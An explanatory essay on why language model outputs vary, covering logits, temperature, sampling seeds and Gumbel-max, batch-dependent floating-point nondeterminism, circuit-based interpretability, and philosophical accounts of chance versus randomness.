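# Unexplained variation in neural network behaviour: chance or undiscovered mechanism?

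## What varies in a network's behaviour, and what counts as explaining it?

A large language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training tunes the weights so that the calculation predicts how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Their behaviour is puzzling in two ways. The same question, worded identically, can get two different answers. And researchers who study how a network arrives at an answer can usually explain only part of its behaviour. The changing answers and the unexplained behaviour have different origins, though both are easily called "noise", and either might involve a mechanism that nobody has found.

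Suppose someone asks a model the same yes-or-no question many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and gets "yes" in about 73% of the runs and "no" in the rest. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) found this kind of variation in *Unstable Intelligence*, where they asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of 719 hypotheses from published business research was true. In the 2025 round, with GPT-5 mini, all ten answers were right for 72.9% of the hypotheses and all ten were wrong for 13.9%. (The 72.9% is a share of hypotheses, not runs, and its closeness to the 73% above is a coincidence.) The answers were mixed for the remaining 13% or so, and in *AI gets a D*, Washington State University's press release about the study, Cicek recalls several hypotheses that split five against five. The share of questions whose answers can vary is probably higher, because ten repetitions will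 miss some variation. A question with a 99% probability of "true" will still get ten identical answers about nine times in ten.

In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They found many of the answers reliable and only a few clear inconsistencies. The service behind a chatbot can also change over ten weeks, which could change the answers.

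### From text to probabilities

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. According to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), this vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A forward pass is one run of the network's computation, from the text so far to a score for every possible next token.

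In a forward pass, each token starts as a list of numbers, and each layer of the network adds to those numbers. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and neurons transform the information at each position. By the last layer, the list at the final position reflects the whole text before it. The network then compares this list with a stored list for each token in the vocabulary, multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products. The total is that token's logit, or raw score. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the final list is (1.0, 0.5). A token whose stored list is (2.0, 1.0) gets a logit of 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5, and a token with (−1.0, 0.0) gets −1.0.

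Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely token.

In the yes/no example, suppose "yes" has a logit of 1, "no" has a logit of 0, and every other token's logit is low enough to ignore. At temperature 1, the probability of "yes" is $e^1/(e^1 + e^0)$ = 2.718/3.718 = 0.731, and the probability of "no" is 0.269. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the logits to 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 7.389/8.389 = 0.881 and 0.119.

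With only two candidates the formula boils down to

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})/T}}$$

so nothing matters except the gap between the logits and the temperature. Logits of 101 and 100 would give the same 73%. The network computes the gap; an engineer or a user picks the temperature. Anyone who asks why the model answers "yes" 73% of the time rather than 88% may have to settle for a dull reply, namely that the temperature was 1.

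Randomness enters only after the network has computed the probabilities, when a separate routine, the sampler, draws one token according to them, typically using a pseudorandom number generator. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the forward pass is deterministic under controlled conditions (same text, same weights, same numerical set-up), and they think it imprecise to call the model itself inherently stochastic. If the sampler is replaced with a rule that always takes the most probable token, the example model outputs "yes" on every run, but its logits are still 1 and 0. The change removes the variation without explaining where the gap between the logits comes from.

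A single forward pass gives the exact probability of a one-word answer. For longer answers, the system appends each chosen token to the text and runs the network again, so an early draw can change the logits for every later token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of only 20 tokens. Researchers therefore have to generate many answers to estimate the probability that a long one ends in "yes".

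Training also involves random choices, chiefly the starting values of the weights and the order of the training texts. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) varied both across fifty training runs to see how much the resulting models differed. The effects of these choices are fixed in the weights once training ends, so they may help to explain why a model has a gap of one, but not why two runs of the same trained model differ.

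### Circuits, and how researchers test them

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the gap by studying how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. Much of the work involves searching for circuits, which are subsets of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of some behaviour. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers who search for circuits assume that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain what the network does, and that a small part of the network carries out this algorithm. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current methods trace what led to one particular token and have more trouble with behaviour that unfolds over many tokens.

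Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) give a very clean example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. One test task was to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. Like the yes/no question, this is a choice between two next tokens. The circuit they found has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, while another goes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it favours the matching mark.

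The standard way to test whether this is the mechanism, and not just a good story, is to switch components off, or ablate them. Gao and colleagues froze each component outside the circuit at its average activation, so that it no longer carried any information about the particular prompt, and the model could still do the task. When they instead froze only the few nodes in the circuit, performance dropped sharply. It helped that they had built the models for this purpose, since circuits in an ordinary network of comparable quality were roughly 16 times larger. They doubt that models like theirs will ever match the most capable systems.

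A circuit can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that when researchers remove a circuit, other components may compensate. A circuit can therefore be enough to produce a behaviour without the intact model depending on it much. A drop in performance after removal can also mislead, because removing a general-purpose component will hurt many largely unrelated tasks.

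The usual score for a circuit working alone is its faithfulness, the share of the full network's performance that it reproduces. The definition in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) is, in essence,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full network}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where $m$ is some measure of performance, averaged over many prompts, and "nothing" means the network with every component ablated. Take the logit gap as the measure in the yes/no example, and suppose that the fully ablated network has a gap of 0. A circuit that produces a gap of 0.6 by itself then has a faithfulness of 0.6. At temperature 1 it would output "yes" with a probability of about 0.65, against 0.73 for the full network. So a circuit can miss two fifths of the gap and still come within nine percentage points of the right probability. How bad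 the shortfall looks depends on what one measures.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how models pick up a labelling task from examples in the prompt. A set of 79 attention heads, working alone at the position where the model has to answer, kept about 60% of the intact model's margin in favour of the right label. An enlarged set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, which could happen if some of the heads left out were reducing the margin for the right label.

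### Three things called unexplained

If the example model outputs "no" on a single run, the question "Why did it answer no?" can mean quite different things.

The question of why the network answered "no" may be about the sampling draw. The forward pass gave "no" a probability of 0.269, and the sampler picked it on this run. Under the same controlled conditions, the network's computation before the draw was identical to that in the runs that produced "yes", so the difference came from outside the network.

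The question may instead be why "no" gets a probability of 27% rather than 2% or 60%. This question covers every run at once, and someone could ask it without having seen the model answer. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw the same distinction in different terms. They define a language model as the neural network that returns a probability distribution over next tokens, and the language model *system* as the software around it, which can be as simple as the model plus a sampling method. Mechanistic interpretability, as they define it, explains why the distribution is as it is. They suggest that explaining what the whole system does is a different task that could become its own field.

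The remaining sense arises only after somebody has proposed an explanation. If the best available circuit yields a gap of 0.6, the other 0.4 is unexplained relative to that circuit, and a better circuit would shrink it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) includes this remainder in its diagrams. The method replaces part of the network with a more readable substitute trained to imitate it. In an 18-layer test model, the best substitute agreed with the original on the most likely next token for half of a set of prompts that excluded easy cases. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the substitute got wrong as "error nodes", so that the totals match the original exactly. The error nodes have no incoming connections, so the diagram shows what they contribute but not where that contribution came from.

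Only the draw can change when someone repeats the prompt. The remainder stays the same because, like the logits, it is part of a deterministic forward pass. The two are easy to confuse because people call both noise.

### What would count as an explanation

Anyone with the weights can redo every multiplication and arrive at a gap of one, so in one sense the 73% is not mysterious. But few people would accept that printout as an explanation. On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, an explanation answers a "why" question by using regularities in the observations to describe them more briefly, in a form that lets someone reproduce them or predict new ones. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace an endless table of a pendulum's positions. The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), adopts the same standard. Brevity alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than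 the original but doesn't help anyone understand the data.

How much an explanation can be compressed also depends on how exact it has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at some chosen scale of precision. One circuit might be enough to explain why "yes" scores higher than "no". Explaining why the gap is 1.00 and not 0.97 requires far more detail, and the last few hundredths may take more words than all the rest.

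There are three possible verdicts on anything that remains unexplained, and the verdict can differ for the draw, the probability and the remainder. One is chance, meaning an objective probability that belongs to the process itself. On this verdict, "no" had a 27% probability, it happened, and there is no further fact of the kind the questioner wanted.

Another is undiscovered mechanism, meaning parts of the system whose interactions produce the phenomenon but which researchers have not yet identified. The missing 0.4 of the gap might come from another circuit, such as one that responds to how the question is phrased. Barez and colleagues report that analyses commonly find a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether the pathway found would have been sufficient by itself.

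The last is a known kind of mechanism with no short description. A researcher can follow each step, since the steps are only multiplications, additions and attention. But the gap of one might be the sum of thousands of small effects in both directions, each learned from different parts of the training text, so that any summary is either wrong or nearly as long as the calculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are optimists about the field, allow that networks sometimes fall back on "bags of faulty heuristics". AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay by a sceptic, treats the difficulty as general, arguing that anyone is unlikely to be able to reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, to a paragraph. Length may not be the only obstacle. Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that some internal computations have no faithful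 description in natural language, because they use concepts for which people have no words. A network could reuse such a concept as a compact unit, and a researcher could measure it without being able to say what it is.

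## Why can the same prompt give different answers?

In the running example, the forward pass has given "yes" a probability of 0.731 and "no" a probability of 0.269. The sampler then picks one word using these probabilities and a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that computes a stream of irregular-looking numbers, each from the one before.

A toy random number generator takes a whole number from 0 to 15, multiplies it by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. The starting number is the seed. A seed of 7 gives 38, which leaves a remainder of 6, and dividing that by 16 gives an output of 0.375. The next step turns the 6 into 33, which leaves 1, for an output of 0.0625. The outputs look irregular, but anyone who has the seed can compute the whole sequence, which starts to repeat after 16 steps. Real generators use far larger numbers and scramble them more thoroughly.

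To pick a token, the sampler can lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. "Yes" takes up the stretch from 0 to 0.731 and "no" takes the rest. With a seed of 7, the 0.375 lands in the "yes" stretch. A seed of 5 gives 28, which leaves 12, or 0.75, so the answer is "no". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens just means 50,000 stretches. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a paper on checking whether AI providers run the models they advertise, note that some common software samples in this way. If the generator spreads its numbers evenly, "no" comes up in about 27% of draws. (The toy generator can only produce 16 values, four of which land on "no", so it manages 25%.)

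### The Gumbel-max method

Most modern inference engines, the programs that run trained models, use a method that looks quite different. They give every token its own random number, add it to the token's logit, and output the token with the highest total. According to Karvonen and colleagues, engines do this because it is more efficient on GPUs, the highly parallel chips that run most language models. The random numbers have to follow a particular lopsided bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, which gives the method its name, Gumbel-max. As a formula,

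$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \left( \frac{z_i}{T} + g_i \right), \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

where $z_i$ and $T$ are the logit and the temperature, as before, and $u_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 from the generator. The double logarithm turns evenly spread numbers into Gumbel noise.

Suppose the generator produces 0.441 for "yes" and 0.800 for "no". The formula turns these into noise of 0.2 and 1.5. At temperature 1, "yes" scores 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and "no" scores 0 + 1.5 = 1.5, so the answer is "no", even though the network's own score was higher for "yes".

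This procedure preserves the network's probabilities. "No" wins whenever its noise exceeds the noise for "yes" by more than the logit gap, which is 1. The difference between two independent Gumbel numbers exceeds $d$ with probability $1/(1+e^d)$, which for $d = 1$ is 26.9%, the same as the softmax probability of "no". Noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 would have given "no" a probability of only 24%.

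Temperature controls how much the noise matters. At temperature 0.5, the same noise would give "yes" a total of 2.2 against 1.5, and "yes" would win. An engine can either divide the logits by the temperature or multiply the noise by it, because multiplying every total by the temperature never changes the winner. As the temperature falls to 0, the scaled noise also falls to 0, and the highest logit always wins.

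*The Concrete Distribution* (2016) points out that Gumbel-max separates the noise in sampling from a deterministic function of that noise and the logits. Rerunning the prompt with the same seed and the same arithmetic therefore makes the generator produce 0.441 and 0.800 again, and "no" wins again by 1.5 to 1.2. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove by induction that this holds for answers of any length. If two runs have the same text so far, they compute the same logits. With the same noise, they then choose the same token, so they still have the same text at the next step.

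A server handles many conversations at once. If they all draw random numbers from a shared generator, the numbers one conversation gets depend on how many others are drawing from it. Zhao and colleagues therefore keep a separate generator state for each request. In tests of *EigenAI* (2026), a system built for repeatable output, 10,000 runs with controlled seeds on one type of GPU produced logits that matched in every bit.

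Above temperature 0, a different seed is enough to explain a different answer. This does not settle whether numbers computed from a seed count as chance.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Users who set the temperature to 0 have often received different answers to the same prompt. At that setting the seed should not matter, and a model with a logit gap of 1 in favour of "yes" should answer "yes" every time. Since there is no sampling noise, the logits must have changed.

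The answers can differ because computers round. A GPU stores numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and rounding makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 at every step, and the total is 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 100 from the first pair and 0.8 from the second, and it rounds their sum, 100.8, to 101. A forward pass contains a vast number of sums like this, with more digits.

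The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches because running them one at a time wastes GPU capacity. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the effect with two processors adding rows of four numbers. If there is only one row, the fastest method is for each processor to add one pair and the machine to combine the results. If there are four rows, each processor can add whole rows from left to right. In the three-digit example, a row that totals 101 when processed alone would total 100 when processed with three others. The number of other requests can therefore change the last digits of a user's logits, although no information leaks from one user's text into another's.

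*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced the variation to differences in the batch of requests that a server processes together. The post rejected the common explanation at the time, which was that a GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds up their results as they arrive. Some GPU operations do work that way, but a typical forward pass contains none of them, and when He multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. A server that gets exactly the same batch of requests will produce exactly the same outputs, but the variation looks random to a user, who can't see or control the rest of the batch.

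The remedy is to rewrite the GPU programs, or kernels, that compute long sums so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. Engineers call this property batch invariance.

### One prompt, a thousand runs

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which end just before Feynman's place of birth. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". Those 8 account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct completions, so at least 72 came from the "Queens" runs, which diverged later. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

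A tiny rounding difference can have such large effects because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of each answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, almost no tokens at the same position matched.

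At temperature 0, rounding can change which token is chosen only if the top two are nearly tied, so it would be unlikely to change the example model's answer, where the gap is 1. Above temperature 0, rounding slightly changes the probabilities from which the sampler draws. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this by running the same prompts 50 times alongside different prompts. The logits varied by similar amounts throughout, but the probabilities changed noticeably only when they were between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. The softmax formula explains why. If the gap in the example grows from 1 to 1.02, the probability of "yes" rises by about 0.4 percentage points, whereas going from 6 to 6.02 adds only 0.005 points. For about 90% of the token probabilities that Fu and colleagues tracked, the range across runs was below 0.01%, and for about 1% it reached 5%.

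On a busy server, therefore, the forward pass does not give exactly 73.1% every time. It is still deterministic under controlled conditions, but these must include the batch size, which few people would have thought of.

I think the episode is instructive for anyone tempted to call leftover variation random.

The accepted explanation was partly right, since rounding is involved, but it was wrong about why the order of addition changes. It also discouraged further investigation, because nobody can do much about processors that finish at unpredictable times. The evidence for the new explanation is unusually good, because changing only the order of the sums made the variation disappear. A month after the blog post, *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) still attributed variation at temperature 0 to "hardware factors like GPU concurrency".

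Besides batch size, the order of addition can change when servers cut long prompts into chunks or reuse stored work from earlier requests. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of two popular engines, vLLM and SGLang. Most configurations passed every test on a Llama model, but all of them produced mismatched logits in every category on a small Gemma model, though mismatched logits do not necessarily change the text. One vLLM configuration matched in none of 90 comparisons that varied the chunks. Qin and colleagues then built an engine that keeps the order of operations constant throughout, and its logits matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Different hardware can still give different results. EigenAI's logits, for example, differed by about one ten-millionth between two generations of Nvidia GPU.

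### What repeatable answers cost

The order of addition changes with the batch because the engine is designed to use the fastest plan for each one, so fixing the order slows it down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers from a small model took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the lab's improved deterministic set-up, a slowdown of about 62%. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of about 34%.

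Much of the work in 2026 has been on avoiding the slow kernels. Gond and colleagues generate text with the ordinary fast kernels, then recheck it in blocks of fixed size and discard everything after the first mismatch. They check only the requests that need repeatable answers. In a test with eleven requests, one of which needed a repeatable answer, their system produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 with no guarantee of repeatability and 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode, which slows down every request in the batch.

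Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch the same size. Their system processes each prompt alone and fills any empty places in the batch with dummy entries, so the fast kernels always add in the same order. It handled 15% to 324% more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it does badly when most of the places are empty. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes using batch-invariant kernels throughout training and use "with minimal performance overhead". *Detent* (November 2026) reported near-normal speed from a system that still chooses among several kernels but keeps the state of the batch from influencing the choice. These figures come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they can't be ranked against each other, but the loss of speed has clearly shrunk. It has not disappeared everywhere, and vLLM's documentation page *Batch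 Invariance* still labels the feature as beta and warns that it may reduce performance.

### What a single repeatable answer can hide

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that determinism is not a good goal, because a language model is by nature a distribution over answers, and reducing it to one answer per prompt conceals both what it can do and how it can fail. In the running example, the model answers "yes" every time at temperature 0, so a tester would never learn that "no" has a probability of 27%. If "no" were a harmful reply, the model would look safer than it is at temperature 1.

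Joshi and colleagues tested 17 models on four language tasks, including reworded versions of the questions. They compared a single answer at temperature 0 with a majority vote over ten answers at temperature 0.7. With voting, Claude's accuracy on the reworded questions was 85% to 91% of its accuracy on the originals, depending on the task, compared with 79% to 82% for single answers.

The comparison is a little unfair, since ten votes have an advantage over one. More importantly, it tests temperature 0, which is different from repeatable arithmetic. Batch-invariant kernels work at any temperature. LMSYS gives each request its own seed and generates the Gumbel noise from it, so sampled answers can vary between seeds but repeat exactly for any one seed. Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic modes for debugging and regression testing, but object to making them the norm for deployment and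 evaluation.

Leaving the rounding differences in place would not be a good way to get varied answers either, because how often they occur depends on the server's traffic and not on the model's probabilities. In the Feynman runs, "Queens" appeared 992 times and "New York City" 8 times. But a rounding difference could only have changed the choice if the two continuations were nearly tied at that token, so sampling at temperature 1 would presumably have started each of them about equally often.

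A tester can observe the model's real variability while keeping the arithmetic fixed. Running the yes/no prompt at temperature 1 with 1,000 different seeds should produce about 269 answers of "no", and reusing any seed reproduces its answer exactly.

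## Is sampling noise chance in the sense that radioactive decay is?

A carbon-14 atom has a 50% probability of decaying within about 5,700 years, and physicists know of nothing about the atom that would let them predict when it will. The example model has a 27% probability of answering "no", but anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can work out the answer in advance. The two cases are therefore different in kind, even though the model may look just as unpredictable as the atom to a user without that information. The everyday words "chance" and "random" blur this distinction.

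### Chance without randomness, and randomness without chance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* treats chance as a feature of the process that produces an outcome. If a tossed coin lands heads, that is due to chance, but if somebody places the coin heads up, it isn't, even though the coin looks the same. The entry treats randomness as a feature of a sequence of outcomes, which is random if it lacks a pattern, whatever process produced it.

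Mathematicians say a sequence lacks a pattern, or is incompressible, if the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the sequence itself. A million ones in a row are compressible, because "print 1 a million times" is enough. Most sequences are incompressible, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. Fewer than one in 500 sequences of a given length have a description that is ten or more bits shorter. No general procedure finds the shortest program for every sequence, so failing to find a pattern doesn't prove that there isn't one.

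A fair coin tossed 1,000 times could land heads more than 700 times. This is extremely unlikely, but if it happened, every toss would still have been a matter of chance, and the sequence would be compressible because a clever code can exploit the long runs of heads. Biased processes produce compressible sequences all the time. Suppose a quantum device with exactly the right bias picked the example model's answers. Each answer would carry about 0.84 bits of information, so 1,000 of them would fit into roughly 840 bits. That is chance without randomness in the strict sense. (There is a looser definition that counts biased sequences as random relative to their probabilities, but it works only for someone who already knows the probabilities.)

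A process can produce random results without involving chance. One example is the baker's transformation, which stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts off the right half, and stacks it on top of the left half. Suppose we apply it repeatedly to a point in the square and, before each step, write down 0 if the point is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right. If the point's horizontal position in binary is 0.1011..., the record begins 1, 0, 1, 1, because each step drops the leading digit. Almost all starting points have patternless digits, so almost all records are random. But the process is deterministic, so the same starting point always gives the same record.

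The noise in a sampler is compressible. The toy generator's entire output from a seed of 7 can be reproduced from its one-line rule and the number 7. The Mersenne twister, a widely used generator, runs for 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 steps before it repeats, but a short program and a seed can still reproduce all of them. Sampling noise therefore isn't random in the strict sense, although nobody could tell by looking at it. It might still be chance, because whether something is chance depends on the process that produced it.

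### What chance is supposed to do

Philosophers agree more about the role of chance than about what it is. Bradley (2017), in *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?*, lists thirteen properties that people have attributed to chance. The most important for a sampler are that chance guides belief, implies a real possibility, and stays the same when someone repeats a trial exactly.

The American philosopher David Lewis called the link with belief the Principal Principle. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance*, it is

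$$C(A \mid \mathrm{ch}(A) = x \text{ and } E) = x$$

where $C$ is a reasonable person's initial degree of belief, $A$ is an outcome, $\mathrm{ch}(A)$ is its chance and $E$ is background evidence. Someone who learns that "no" has a chance of 0.269, and knows nothing else of relevance, should be 26.9% confident that the answer will be "no". The evidence has to be "admissible", which means that it bears on the outcome only by way of the chance. A reliable message from the future would not be admissible, but Lewis thought that facts about the past and the laws of nature generally were.

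Under the principle, a quantity is not a chance merely because it obeys the axioms of probability. Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, points out that the areas of regions on a table top obey these axioms, yet nobody should base a degree of belief on those areas.

If an outcome has a chance above zero, it must be possible given the same history and the same laws. But physical laws can allow several outcomes without assigning them chances. The philosopher John Norton described a mass at rest on top of a dome of a particular shape. Newton's equations allow the mass to stay there for ever or to start sliding at any time and in any direction, but they give no probabilities for when it might start.

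The requirement about repeated trials depends on what counts as a repeat. Bradley discusses a biased coin whose bias has less effect in the Moon's weaker gravity. A repeat therefore has to duplicate the gravity, the air and the way someone flips the coin, as well as the coin itself.

Radioactive decay does well on all three counts, at least on the standard reading of quantum mechanics. Two atoms in exactly the same state have the same probability of decaying, yet one may decay today and the other thousands of years from now. That probability is also the best guide to belief that anyone could have. Bell's theorem, which concerns pairs of entangled particles, rules out treating quantum probabilities as ignorance of hidden local properties. The verdict is not quite secure, because some deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics also fit the experiments. In one of these, Bohmian mechanics,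 decay would be more like a coin toss whose starting state nobody can find out.

A coin toss is a weaker candidate for chance than radioactive decay. Nearly everybody can reasonably be 50% confident of heads, but if classical mechanics governs the toss, someone who measured the speed and spin precisely enough could predict the result while the coin was in the air. Exact duplicates of that toss would all land the same way, even though another ordinary toss of the same coin has a 50% probability of heads.

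The conflict is clear with the seeded sampler. In the toy version, a seed of 7 gives "yes" and a seed of 5 gives "no". The seed exists before the draw, so it is a fact about the past and should be admissible. But someone who knows that the seed is 5 and is still only 27% confident of "no" is making a mistake. So either the seed is inadmissible or 0.269 was never the chance of "no". The run with seed 5 also cannot end in "yes", and exact duplicates of it always give the same answer.

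### Can a deterministic process have chances?

Whether this disqualifies the sampler depends on what chance is. On the simplest account, the chance of "no" is the frequency with which it comes up. But frequencies can be misleading. If a user runs the prompt once and gets "no", the frequency is 100%. Even in an endless series, the toy generator would give "no" 25% of the time, although the network computed a probability of 26.9%. For real chance processes, an endless series would not settle the chance either, because a fair coin could land heads forever, and many philosophers doubt that there is any fact about how tosses that never happen would have gone.

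Karl Popper, among others, held that a chance is a propensity, the strength of a set-up's tendency to produce an outcome. This account fits radioactive decay but rules out chance in the sampler because, as Loewer notes, if a deterministic law takes one state to the next, the tendency to produce that next state has a strength of 1.

Lewis's own proposal was the best-system account, on which the chances are any probabilities included in the best summary of the whole history of the world as a set of axioms. The best summary is the one that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit with what happened. Schwarz (2014), in *Best System Approaches to Chance*, describes chance on this view as a kind of statistical summary of actual outcomes, not a fundamental physical quantity.

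Lewis denied that a deterministic world could contain chances other than 0 and 1. The idea goes back at least to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of everything at one moment. Nothing would be uncertain to it, so one might conclude that probabilities in a deterministic world only measure ignorance.

Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues that no event in a deterministic world has a chance strictly between 0 and 1. One of the arguments, as Glynn (2010) sets it out in *Deterministic Chance*, begins by supposing that some event does have such a chance. If the event happens, the laws and the past together entail that it happens, so anyone who knew them should be certain of it. Lewis counted the laws and the past as admissible information, so this person's confidence must equal the chance. The chance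 is then 1, which contradicts the supposition. If the event does not happen, the same reasoning makes the chance 0. Schaffer argues similarly from possibility, since the same past and the same deterministic laws never allow a different outcome.

Loewer had argued that something must be wrong with this kind of reasoning. Physicists explain why ice melts in warm water by saying that an overwhelmingly probable set of the possible molecular arrangements leads to melting, while a few would lead to a bigger ice cube in warmer water. If that probability only measures someone's ignorance, it can't explain why the ice melts, because the ice melts whatever people know. Loewer answers this problem with the best-system account. Newton's laws, a low-entropy beginning of the universe and a uniform probability distribution over its possible starting states make a compact summary from which the laws of heat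 follow. On this account, the probabilities in that summary are chances even though the motion is deterministic.

Schaffer replies that the laws plus the exact starting state would be a more informative summary, because they entail every detail of history. It is unclear how simple the exact starting state of a universe is, but for a sampler we can count the bits. If a million yes/no answers come from one stream of noise, a short program and one seed reproduce all of them, and the probability seems a poor substitute. But if every request has its own 64-bit seed, listing the seeds takes 64 million bits, while the answers themselves would fit into one million. Unless a short rule also generated the seeds, "73% yes, 27% no" is a much better summary.

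Glynn argues instead that chances are relative to levels. If two pea plants that each carry a dominant and a recessive gene for both shape and colour are crossed, Mendel's laws give the offspring a chance of ¾ × ¼ = 0.1875 of having round, green peas. In a Newtonian world, the exact state of every particle at the time of the cross would already determine whether it does, so the chance at the level of physics would be 0 or 1. Glynn sees no contradiction in an outcome having different chances at different levels, just as it can have different chances at noon and at one o'clock. What counts as admissible also depends on the level. For the genetic chance, the laws of genetics are admissible, but the laws of particle physics are not because they carry extra information about the offspring. Glynn thinks Schaffer's argument goes wrong by using all the laws at once.

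In the example model, "no" has a chance of 0.269 at the level of prompts and a chance of 0 or 1 at the level of seeds. With the random numbers from the earlier Gumbel-max example, 0.441 and 0.800, the Gumbel-max method outputs "no". A sampler that lays the probabilities along a line and uses the 0.441 outputs "yes". Both methods produce "no" in 27% of runs, so changing the method can change the answer for a given seed without changing the probability for the prompt. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to an existing technique for inferring what a model would have answered to a different prompt, partly because the technique assumes that one can change how the sampler works in this way.

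The disagreement has limited practical effect. Glynn finds it plausible that someone who knew all the laws and the whole past should go by the chance of 0 or 1, so both camps would give the same advice to a person who knows the seed. They disagree about whether the 27% is a fact about the system or only reflects other people's ignorance of the seed. For a language model, the 27% is hard to see as mere ignorance, because the network computes that number whether or not anybody knows the seed.

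However, computing a number does not make it a probability. Under a rule that always picks the top token, "no" still has a value of 0.269 but never appears. The value is then like an area on Loewer's table top. When the model's output is sampled instead, the value is a guide to that output only because the sampler's draws spread out in the right way.

### Stable odds from a deterministic wheel

The method of arbitrary functions explains how a deterministic device can spread its outcomes so reliably. According to a book synopsis at the bookseller Blackwell's, Henri Poincaré put it forward in 1896 and Hopf developed it in the 1930s. If a wheel has narrow red and black wedges of equal size, and its starting speed alone determines where it stops, the result switches between red and black many times as the speed rises. A croupier may favour some speeds over others, but unless that preference varies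 sharply between almost identical speeds, each narrow band of speeds that gives red has a neighbouring band of nearly equal probability that gives black.

Suppose there are 100 such bands between zero and the top speed, with black as the fastest, and the croupier favours hard spins, so that the probability of a speed rises in proportion to the speed. Black then comes up 50.5% of the time. With 1,000 bands, the figure is 50.05%. The croupier's habits, the "arbitrary function", hardly affect the result. If the red wedges covered 73% of the wheel, almost any croupier would produce about 73% red.

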